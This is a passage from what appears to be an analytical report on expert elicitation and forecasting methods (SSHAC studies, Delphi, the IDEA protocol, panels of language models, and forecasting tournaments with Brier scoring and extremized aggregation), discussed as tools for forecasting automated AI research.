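Other critics object to the numbers themselves. MacGillivray cites some who have called the outputs of seismic hazard analysis "statistical nonsense" and a product of "opinions and ad hoc choices". He replies that these critics accept only long-run frequencies as probabilities, whereas risk analysis has always used probabilities to express degrees of belief. This answers the charge that the numbers are meaningless, but not the charge that they are too precise, since a degree of belief can also be stated with more digits than the evidence supports.

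The order of magnitude of the Yucca Mountain estimate is much firmer than its exact digits. Using only the longest or only the shortest of each expert's maximum dike lengths changes the combined mean by about 30%. Four ways of modeling where volcanoes form give means within a factor of two of one another. Treating eruptions as points instead of dikes lowers the mean from 15 per billion years to 5.7. The "5" in "15" therefore carries almost no information, and later documents disagree on it. *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada* gives the 1996 mean as 16, and the 2008 abstract on the new data gives 17. People quote these estimates with false precision, and rounding fixes most of the problem. The problem would be more serious in a study of automated AI research if a reader compared 22% with 26% and thought that something had changed.

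### Checking the estimates against the ground

None of these arguments establishes whether the procedure makes estimates more accurate. The NRC accepts that no quantitative test can settle the matter, and adds that if one existed, nobody would need a SSHAC study. That is true of a test available at the time of the study, but evidence that arrives later, or that geologists find elsewhere, could still count against an estimate.

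One way to test hazard maps is to compare them with the earthquakes that follow. MacGillivray reports that several recent large earthquakes struck regions that earlier analyses had rated as low hazard, and that Stein and Stein took such cases as evidence against the whole method behind those analyses. He considers this "naive falsificationism", because the cause might be bad input data, a coding error, an unsuitable statistic or chance. Earthquakes can still happen where their probability is low. But if any surprise can be attributed to chance, no earthquake could count as evidence against the maps, so the fair test is to count surprises over many places.

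Such counts take a very long time at the levels that matter for reactors. Suppose a study estimates, for each of 100 independent sites, the level of shaking that the site should exceed once in 10,000 years. If the estimates are right, the expected total over 50 years is 0.5 exceedances, and the chance of seeing none is 61%. If the true rate is twice as high, that chance is still 37%. Real sites provide even less information, since one earthquake can shake several of them at once.

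A hazard map's clear failure would also be weak evidence about the SSHAC procedure in particular, because most hazard maps are not SSHAC studies. USGS notes that the official US maps share many features of a Level 3 study but don't attempt to capture the full range of expert interpretation. A map may also be wrong because every expert accepted the same mistaken seismology, in which case a simple survey of those experts would have failed too.

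Fragile rock formations provide a longer record. A boulder balanced on a narrow base would have fallen if the ground had ever shaken hard enough, so a boulder that has stood for 10,000 years puts a limit on past shaking. If shaking strong enough to topple it happened once in 1,000 years on average, the boulder would have had only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving, assuming that such earthquakes occur at random. A study with that estimate is almost certainly wrong, unless geologists have misjudged the boulder's age or strength. If the estimate is once in 10,000 years, the chance of survival is 37%, so the boulder can't show whether the estimate is right.

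This kind of evidence became important because of another SSHAC study at Yucca Mountain, a 1998 Level 4 analysis of earthquakes. When analysts extended its results to shaking with an annual chance of one in 100 million, the ground motions were extremely large. The Department of Energy then funded a five-year program on extreme ground motion, and USGS describes considerable progress in applying physical limits and fragile formations to such rare events. PEGASOS responded to the problem by setting maximum ground motions. Expert discussion and peer review had evidently not been enough to keep estimates for the rarest shaking within reasonable bounds, though the Yucca Mountain study was designed for more frequent shaking. Balanced rocks can only reveal estimates that are too high, however, because a region where every boulder has fallen may have had one strong earthquake or fifty.

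Repeating a study is the only one of these checks that tests the procedure directly, and it measures consistency rather than accuracy. Two panels could agree because they both learned the same mistake from the same database. Disagreement would be more informative, since at least one panel would have to be wrong. The right experiment would give the same data to two panels with different facilitators, and the same question to a third group using a cheaper method. USGS stated in 2009 that nobody had repeated the process with a different group of experts to verify that a study had captured the full range of informed views. The Yucca Mountain update changed the data but kept the facilitators, and the Swiss refinement changed the data and methods, so neither isolates the effect of the procedure.

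## The Delphi method, and a workshop that used a version of it on AI research

Researchers have tested the Delphi method by giving questions with known answers to groups that used it and to groups that used a simpler procedure, then comparing the errors. Nobody has tested the SSHAC procedure this way. Most of the participants were students answering almanac questions, so the results may not apply to experts on AI. But they show how people tend to react to one another's estimates, which matters for any panel.

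### Anonymous answers in rounds

RAND, a research organization in California, had been looking for better ways to combine expert opinions since its early days. In 1953 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer let experts see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. This grew into the procedure known as Delphi, a name Dalkey thought misleading because the procedure bore little resemblance to an oracle.

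*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes three features of the method. Panel members answer a questionnaire alone, and nobody learns who gave which answer. Between rounds, a facilitator sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers), and the members may revise their answers. After the last round, the median becomes the group's answer, however much the members still disagree.

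Each feature is meant to solve a problem with meetings. Anonymity weakens the influence of whoever talks most, and Dalkey notes that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. The controlled summary leaves out talk that serves personal or group interests. Because the final answer is a statistic, nobody has to give in to the majority, and every opinion counts. Delphi also takes much less effort than a conference. In 1969 Dalkey guessed that well over a hundred Delphi studies were finished, under way or planned, many of them industrial forecasts of new technology.

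Much of Delphi's benefit comes from combining the individual answers, before anyone revises them. The group's median is always at least as close to the true answer as half of the individual answers are. A fair test of Delphi therefore compares the final median with a plain average or median of independent estimates, not with a typical member's guess.

### Against an average and against a meeting

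In the standard review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) found that Delphi was more accurate than a simple statistical combination of independent estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures.

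The first score is hard to attribute to luck, since 14 coin tosses produce 12 or more heads less than 1% of the time. The second is much weaker evidence. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) dropped two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which left a score of three to one. Four coin tosses produce at least three heads 31% of the time. A tally of studies also doesn't measure the size of the advantage.

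RAND's own experiments suggest that the Delphi method has only a small advantage over discussion. In one, ten graduate students in two groups of five answered half of 20 questions by discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth 13 times and the group's agreed answer seven times, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another, 23 people saw the group's median and quartiles, revised their estimates, and then talked in groups of two or three before revising again. Of the 20 medians, eight improved and four worsened after the feedback, while nine improved and eight worsened after the discussion.

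Dalkey also reports an experiment in which Campbell had graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups that chose their own way of working were more accurate on two. When Campbell then brought the Delphi groups together to talk, they made seven of their nine answers worse. The other groups improved six of nine by talking, so discussion may do more harm to estimates that people have already refined.

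In a larger comparison, Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each of four methods. They gave every group the same ten questions, all with percentages as answers, such as what share of Americans were 65 or older in 2000.

| Method | What the group did | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Gave two rounds of anonymous estimates by computer, with optional comments | 5.62 |
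| Nominal group | Estimated alone, discussed, then estimated alone again | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | Traded shares that paid out the correct answer | 7.07 |
| Meeting | Talked until they had a group estimate | 7.21 |

Delphi's average error was 22% lower than the meetings', but the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi did significantly better than meetings on two questions and significantly worse on none. It was also the only method that significantly improved on the average of the members' own first estimates, though Graefe and Armstrong call the gains modest.

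The failure to find significant differences is only weak evidence that the methods perform equally well, because 11 groups per method is a very small sample. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, calculate that detecting a moderate difference between Delphi groups of five and groups of nine would take 60 groups of each size, or 840 people. They suspect this is why nobody has run such a study.

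The experiment's conditions also favored the meetings, because the students had no boss in the room and no specialized knowledge to share. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to have a bigger advantage when some members outrank others or when each knows something different, and both would probably be true of a panel on AI research. Rowe and Wright similarly argue that a Delphi study run as its inventors intended might do better than the usual laboratory version. Both arguments are reasonable, but the experiments needed to test them are still missing.

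### Toward the truth, or toward the middle

The estimates of Delphi panelists reliably converge, but they don't necessarily become more accurate. Suppose five people estimate 20, 30, 40, 70 and 90, and the true answer is 30. The median is 40. If the two people with the highest estimates move to 40 after seeing it, the spread shrinks a great deal but the median stays at 40. The median improves only if someone who estimated 40 or more moves below 40. If the person at 70 moves to 30, for instance, the median becomes 30.

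In Dalkey's experiments, the second-round median was more accurate than the first on 89 questions, the same on 80 and less accurate on 51. When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time, which is better than chance, but the average improvement was small.

Dalkey explained part of the improvement without assuming any learning, because people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than people who changed them. Suppose the truth is 30, half the group averages 30 and keeps its answers, and the other half averages 80. The group's mean is 55. If the second half moves to 55, the new mean is 42.5, and the group has halved its error because the people who knew less were more willing to move. This effect did not account for all of the improvement, so feedback must also have prompted some people to use knowledge they had not used at first. But the "pull of the median", as Dalkey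 called it, was much stronger than the pull of the true answer.

This mechanism works only if the people who hold firm know more than those who change their answers. People who are sure of their answers to almanac questions often have good reason to be, but forecasters of automated AI research get almost no feedback that would teach them when to be sure. Bolger and Wright warn in *Improving the Delphi process* that a panelist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise, and that pressure toward consensus survives even in anonymous panels.

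The convergence also makes the final answers look more certain than they are. In the first round, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, so disagreement was a useful warning of error. By the second round, the spread had shrunk more than the error had. Using the final spread of a Delphi panel to measure uncertainty about AI would therefore give too narrow a range.

Dalkey tested whether people's answers improve when they see the reasons behind other answers as well as the numbers. People with outlying answers wrote down their reasons, and the organizers summarized these for the group. This did not make the answers more accurate or increase the improvement between rounds. Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, argue instead that this kind of feedback is the key to people changing their answers for the better.

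In an experiment by Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 252 people made ten yes-or-no forecasts about the near future and gave reasons. Each person then saw between 6 and 18 other people's answers and could revise their own. The researchers chose these answers so that two thirds of them always contradicted the participant, whether or not the participant was right. Some participants saw three different reasons for each side, and others saw versions of a single reason. The number of answers influenced how often people changed their minds, but neither that number nor the variety of reasons had a detectable effect on how much accuracy improved.

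Giving panelists new information has worked better. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, added a relevant fact to the usual median and quartiles, and accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount. They also tested Dalkey's proposal to weaken the pull of the median by telling people where their own answers ranked in the group, but this worked no better than the ordinary summary. The experiments give no good evidence that sharing reasons improves accuracy more than sharing numbers. There is some evidence that adding facts helps more than either, which favors spending a panel's time on data.

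### Putting the conversation back

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a version of Delphi that allows discussion. Each expert first researches the question and privately gives an estimate with reasons. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates and reasons without names, and the group discusses them. Then each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organizers average these. In one version that Bolger and Wright describe, the experts have a couple of weeks for their research, and the organizers can give more weight to experts who did well on earlier questions.

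The order of steps is similar to that used by the nominal groups in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, and those groups did about as well as the Delphi groups. This is indirect evidence that holding a discussion between two rounds of private estimates does little harm, though it doesn't show that it helps.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, used the IDEA protocol for a workshop on automated AI research. They preferred it to Delphi because they did not want to force experts to agree on a probability. Dalkey's version of Delphi never required agreement either, but many later organizers have kept running rounds until the answers stop changing. Anderson-Samways and Delaney acknowledge that IDEA is too new for anyone to know how accurate it is over long periods, and they found only two studies of Delphi's accuracy over decades.

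### Who would build the first tenfold system

The workshop concerned the first AI system that makes research on better algorithms ten times as fast. Participants assumed that someone would develop this system in the United States by the end of 2035, and estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would build and acquire it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy after training would not have been enough.

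The answers therefore don't show whether or when AI research will speed up tenfold. Someone who thought such a system had a 2% chance of existing by 2035 could have given the same answer as someone who was certain it would exist by then. But the answer depends on when participants expected the system to arrive, if it arrives. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that the government would lead the project if the system comes before 2029, and a 50% chance if it comes later. If the two periods are equally likely, the forecaster's answer is 30%. If there is an 80% chance that the system comes early, it is 18%. Anyone who has moved their expected date earlier since the workshop, as the AI Futures Project has, might now give a lower number without having learned anything about the government.

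The organizers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy, whose experience included the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory. Only one of the 11 was an expert on the technical side of AI development, which may be enough for forecasting who will build a system but would not be enough for forecasting when it will be built.

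The workshop took place online and lasted three hours:

1. A professional forecaster trained the participants in giving probabilities and ranges, and the organizers clarified the definitions.
2. Each participant privately entered a forecast and reasons.
3. The organizers revealed everyone's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms.
4. They presented data on past innovations, and participants could update their forecasts.
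5. A facilitator from RAND led a discussion.
6. Participants made their final forecasts.

The data covered 35 American innovations in five reference classes, which are groups of earlier cases that resemble the one being forecast.

| Reference class | Share led by the government | How the new system might resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 78% | It could be extremely expensive |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | It is difficult to build, and the payoff is uncertain |
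| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It could do great good or great harm |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It would affect many industries |
| Earlier AI systems | 23% | It belongs to the same field, where private companies have usually led |

Which class is right is a matter of judgment, and the choice can move the answer from 23% to 78%. Participants also had an interactive tool that combined the classes using weights they chose. Equal weights gave 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%.

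The participants' final forecasts were much lower, at 34% on average. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Four participants said the government would probably rather support private companies than lead, and four said the system might arrive before the government had organized a project. Three thought that competition with China or another threat to national security could push the government to take charge.

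Participants also divided their probability among five kinds of government-led project. A consortium of several laboratories got 14%, a single private contractor 9%, a government laboratory 4%, a company nationalized partway through the work 4%, and a company that the government legally forces to do the work 3%. These add up to 34%, and for 10 of the 11 participants the sum of the parts was within one percentage point of their overall forecast. This shows that they understood the categories, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

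The 12-point gap between the two groups is hard to interpret. The policy experts may have known more about what the government would do, or people who have worked in national security may overestimate the government's role. The forecasters had good track records, but mostly on shorter-term questions. With five or six people in each group, the gap could also reflect who accepted the invitation.

Each participant also gave a 90% interval, which on average ran from 11% to 61%. To define an interval around the probability of a single event, the organizers asked participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information one could gather. The interval was the range in which that forecaster's answer would probably fall.

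Averaging the ends of the intervals can hide disagreement. If one person says 0–20% and another says 60–80%, the average interval is 30–50%, which overlaps with neither person's range. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also tried three other statistical methods, including one that pooled whole distributions, and the results did not change dramatically.

### Why hardly anyone moved

Anderson-Samways and Delaney observed that every participant revised their forecasts, but only by fairly small amounts on average. The first forecasts also predicted the final ones very well, with an R² of 0.9, meaning that a straight line fitted to the first forecasts accounts for 90% of the variation in the final ones. This is weaker evidence, because a high R² does not by itself show that people changed their forecasts only a little. If three people start at 10%, 30% and 50% and end at 20%, 30% and 40%, R² is 1,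 even though they have halved their disagreement.

Eight of the 11 participants wrote that the data on past innovations had led them to raise their forecasts, and those who named a particular class of innovation mentioned megaprojects most often. The final forecasts tracked the initial ones slightly more closely than they tracked the forecasts made just after participants saw the data, so some people may have changed their forecasts and then moved partway back during the discussion. With 11 people, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

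The intervals suggest one explanation. Their average width was about 50 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 15 points if the distributions are close to normal. The participants therefore thought that complete information would typically move their forecasts by about 15 points. Since they moved much less, the workshop cannot have supplied much of the information they thought they lacked. The intervals also did not shrink, with the average width going from 48.9 points to 50.1. The two participants with the lowest final forecasts widened theirs considerably, one of them from 2–16% to 0–35%. They may have learned from the others that they had been overconfident, which is a benefit that an average forecast doesn't show.

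Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the uncertainty is considerable and hard to resolve. The disagreement may concern questions that no available data can settle, such as how a future president would react to a crisis.

However, the format may also have been to blame. The participants had only three hours to absorb ten other people's reasons and 35 historical cases, whereas a SSHAC panel would spend a year or more on such material. They had also written down a number and a justification before they heard anyone else, and they may have anchored on these, as the NRC would have warned. But Delphi needs those first private estimates, because without them the group would have no independent opinions to combine.

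A third possibility is that the participants were right not to change their forecasts. Dalkey saw his students converge without learning, and the participants avoided this. The wide spread of their final forecasts probably gives a truer picture than a narrow one would have. But if nobody changes their forecast, the final average is little more than the average of 11 independent opinions, which an email survey could have collected in a few minutes. A comparison group that spent the same three hours reading alone would have helped distinguish these explanations.

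### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. They replaced the experts and the facilitator with language models. Each panel had five copies of one model, instructed to play different experts, and another copy summarized the answers between rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested whether such panels could predict facts that were already known. They gave each panel the success rates of various AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked it to predict the hidden rate of another agent. Across three benchmarks, the estimates from panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents. Most or all of the correlation disappeared when Lorenz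 and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels were evidently using prior information about each agent.

These results are good, but they are not evidence for Delphi, because Lorenz and Fritz used only a single round in this test and the simulated experts never saw one another's answers. They were also overconfident, since their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, calibration was worst when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Forecasting automated AI research means predicting systems better than any that exist, which is much closer to this case than to filling a gap in a table.

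Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. This time they used two rounds. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities and differed most on distant dates and open-ended counts, where all the panels were least certain. Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than agreement with the facts, particularly for models trained on experts' writing.

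The most useful result may be that the simulated panels consistently differed from the human experts on one question about ransomware. Their written reasons showed that the question was ambiguous, and after Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, the simulated panels gave consistent estimates. An organizer could use a simulated panel to find badly worded questions before experts spend time on them. A trial run of Anthropic's February survey might have shown that people could interpret the threshold differently.

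Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested the exchange of opinions itself. They used 202 forecasting tournament questions that had opened after the models' training data ended and whose outcomes were already known. Three models forecast each question separately, then read one another's forecasts and reasons and forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of the same model. The models in a group either all received the same background information or each received a different part of it.

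| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. The improvement in the first row is equivalent to raising that probability from about 60.6% to 61.8%. It is the only statistically significant change, but it is suggestive at best because it would not be significant after the usual correction for four comparisons, which requires a *p*-value below 0.0125.

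The pattern still makes sense, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Reading one another's reasons gives them little that could correct an error and may only make them more confident. Dividing the information should have made the exchange more valuable, but it had no clear effect, perhaps because the background information itself did not improve the models' forecasts.

Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But a panel of five invented experts all run on the same model looks more like Schneider and Schramm's groups of copies than like their mixed groups. Someone who wanted a simulated panel on automated AI research would do better to use models from several companies, though those models have also learned from much of the same text.

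## Forecasting tournaments and the scoring of forecasters

In a forecasting tournament, the organizers write questions that events will settle by a stated date, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. Participants enter probabilities and can change them until the question closes. The organizers then calculate a Brier score for each forecast and average each participant's scores. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains that because everyone answers the same questions under the same scoring rule, a tournament can show which people, teams or formulas are most accurate on which topics.

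For forecasts of automated AI research, a tournament can only identify people and methods that have done well on other questions, so its value depends on whether they are also accurate on this topic.

### The US intelligence tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored a tournament in which five university groups competed to produce the most accurate forecasts of world politics. One group, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments as part of its entry and had the best forecasts in each of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on those two years, which covered 199 questions open for an average of 102 days.

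In the first year, the project randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to nine conditions. A third of the conditions involved no training. In the others, people spent about 45 minutes learning either to imagine alternative scenarios or to reason about probability, for instance by looking for comparable past cases and averaging estimates from several sources. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of others' forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25 who shared news and criticized one another's reasoning. Team members still entered their own forecasts.

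Forecasters trained in probability were more accurate than those trained in scenarios, who were more accurate than those with no training. People who saw others' forecasts were more accurate than those who did not, and team members were more accurate still. Seeing the distribution of other forecasts is close to the feedback a Delphi panel gets, so the experiment supports giving that feedback, though it supports discussion more strongly.

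The table shows average Brier scores from the second year. Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so their scores on a yes-or-no question are twice as high as under the definition used so far. Under their method, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.50.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
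| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams of superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the score of people working alone by 8%. Teamwork without training lowered it by 18%, and the two together lowered it by 28%. These effects are large for such inexpensive measures, but they apply to individual forecasts, and a decision-maker would normally combine many. Team members' forecasts contain less random error, so averaging them removes less, and some of the teams' advantage should disappear once the forecasts are combined.

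The superforecasters were the top 2% of the first year's participants, 60 people whom the project put into five teams of 12. They did not fall back toward the average in the second year, as they would have if their early success had been luck, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports the same result for two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), covering 743 of the participants, also found forecasting skill surprisingly consistent over time. Better forecasters scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

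The causes of the gap between superforecasters and trained teams are harder to identify. The project chose the superforecasters for their results, so the last row of the table combines the effects of talent, excellent teammates, and being called a superforecaster. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. To separate these causes, the project would have had to leave some of its best forecasters in ordinary teams.

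Even good forecasters score badly when something improbable happens. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. Such incidents had occurred in about one in five four-month periods, and the best forecasters started near 20% and lowered their forecasts as time passed. Three weeks before the deadline, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer "yes". Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained individuals working alone. Those scores correspond to forecasts of roughly 15% and 19%, and the lower forecast may well have been the better judgment.

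The tournament's questions also had short horizons, which *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) puts at a few weeks to several months. Participants got clear, repeated feedback, which forecasters of automated AI research lack.

### Combining the forecasts

Tournament organizers, like a panel's facilitator, must combine many forecasts into one. Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 80%.

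| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 32% |
| Median | 25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 26% |
| Geometric mean of odds, squared | 11% |

The mean is the equally weighted linear pool, and the forecaster who said 80% strongly influences it. If that forecaster had said 60%, the mean would have fallen to 28% and the median would not have changed.

The third method converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The five forecasts become 1/19, 1/9, 1/3, 2/3 and 4. Their product is about 0.0052, and its fifth root is 0.35. Odds of 0.35 to 1 are a probability of 0.35/1.35, or 26%. Squaring the odds gives 0.12, which is a probability of 11%. Forecasters call this last step extremizing, or sharpening, because it pushes the probability away from 50% and toward 0 or 100%.

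*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) explains why sharpening can help. The first reason is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100%. If the right answer is 3%, random errors can be much larger upward than downward, so they push the mean toward 50%. The median does not have this problem, and the geometric mean of odds arguably doesn't either. The second reason is more important and applies to all three methods. Each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and is properly cautious as a result.

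How far to sharpen therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. When five people all start at 50%, one should raise the pooled odds to the fifth power if their evidence is entirely separate, and leave the odds alone if it is all the same. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, fitted a formula of this kind to forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it was more accurate than several widely used alternatives. According to the forum post *Aggregating forecasts*, the power that minimized the Brier score was between 1.161 and 3.921, a range that includes squaring. Applied to the five forecasts, the low end gives 23% and the high end less than 2%. Another post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, is skeptical of sharpening because the analyst can freely choose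 a power that largely determines the answer.

Sharpening can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue that forecasts should be moved away from the base rate that everyone started from, not from 50%. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a forecast of 40% there is bolder than one of 30%, even though it is closer to 50%. Each forecaster's number already includes the base rate, so an average counts it several times. Correcting for this moves the estimate away from the base rate.

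Suppose the five forecasters all started from a base rate of 10%. Their pooled estimate of 26% is higher, so their evidence on balance favors the event, and sharpening should raise the estimate. Doubling its distance from 10% in log odds gives 52%, whereas doubling its distance from 50% gives 11%. Forecasters of automated AI research have no agreed base rate, so they could not agree on whether sharpening should raise or lower their estimate.

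Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that when experts share information that the decision-maker lacks, the best estimate may be less extreme than the average. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found something similar when they tested several methods on the intelligence tournament's data. They divided forecasting errors into bias, missing information and noise. For untrained individuals forecasting 30 days ahead, averaging probabilities canceled noise, which lowered the Brier score (on the usual scale from 0 to 1) by about 0.07, but it also added bias and lost information, which raised the score by 0.02. A more elaborate formula, which assumes that people disagree partly because they know different things, did better on people working alone. It did worse than a simple average of transformed probabilities when nearly all the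 forecasters were on the same team, because their disagreements were almost entirely noise.

Sharpening is therefore justified when forecasters have worked separately from different evidence, share a known starting point, and have answered enough similar questions for an analyst to fit the power to the results. A panel that has spent months on a shared database does not meet the first condition, and no panel on automated AI research meets the last. Such panels lose little by being small, though, since Satopää and colleagues found that enlarging a crowd from five to 75 forecasters improved simple averages only slightly.

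Averaging odds has another drawback when experts forecast a date, because the pooled probabilities may not add up correctly. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, also a forum post, gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5% instead of 100%. It also gives 67.5% to "one of the first two", although their separate probabilities add up to 65%. A distribution over years would have the same problem, whereas the linear pool always adds up. The linear pool is also the natural choice when each expert relies on a different model and only one can be right, which is how a logic tree treats its branches.

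### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, comes much closer to the subject of AI. The institute reports that 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics took part. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about threats to humanity by 2100, and the organizers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

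Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The participants in the IDEA workshop on the first tenfold AI system also barely changed their views. One possible explanation was that they had only three hours, but this is less convincing given how little views changed over four months in the tournament.

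By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI advances that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The top score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
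| The top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups did poorly. If the four rows are treated as yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Sharpening the forecasts would have made the scores worse, since squaring the odds of a 9.7% forecast lowers it to 1.1%.

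The four outcomes in the table favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, they would do so by about 65 to one. But all four resulted from language models improving faster than either group expected, so the strength of the evidence is closer to that of a single row, which is between two and four to one.

Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts lost their lead partly on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60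 million. In all of these cases, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would therefore do well on the AI questions even without skill at forecasting AI.

Individual participants also failed to beat two trivial formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The questions favored these formulas, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, anyone who proposes an expensive panel on AI should first check what trend extrapolation would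 predict.

The most important result for automated AI research is that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. A government could not have used accuracy over the last three years to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe. Forecasting skill may still carry over to the long run, since 38 questions, many of them related, rank people too roughly to rule out a modest correlation. But no one has yet found the link that would let a tournament settle the long-run dispute. More of the questions will resolve in 2030.

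### Later scorecards

Superforecasters misjudged AI progress outside the 2022 tournament as well. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that compared benchmark forecasts with results from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

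A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 had a better result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the scores.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
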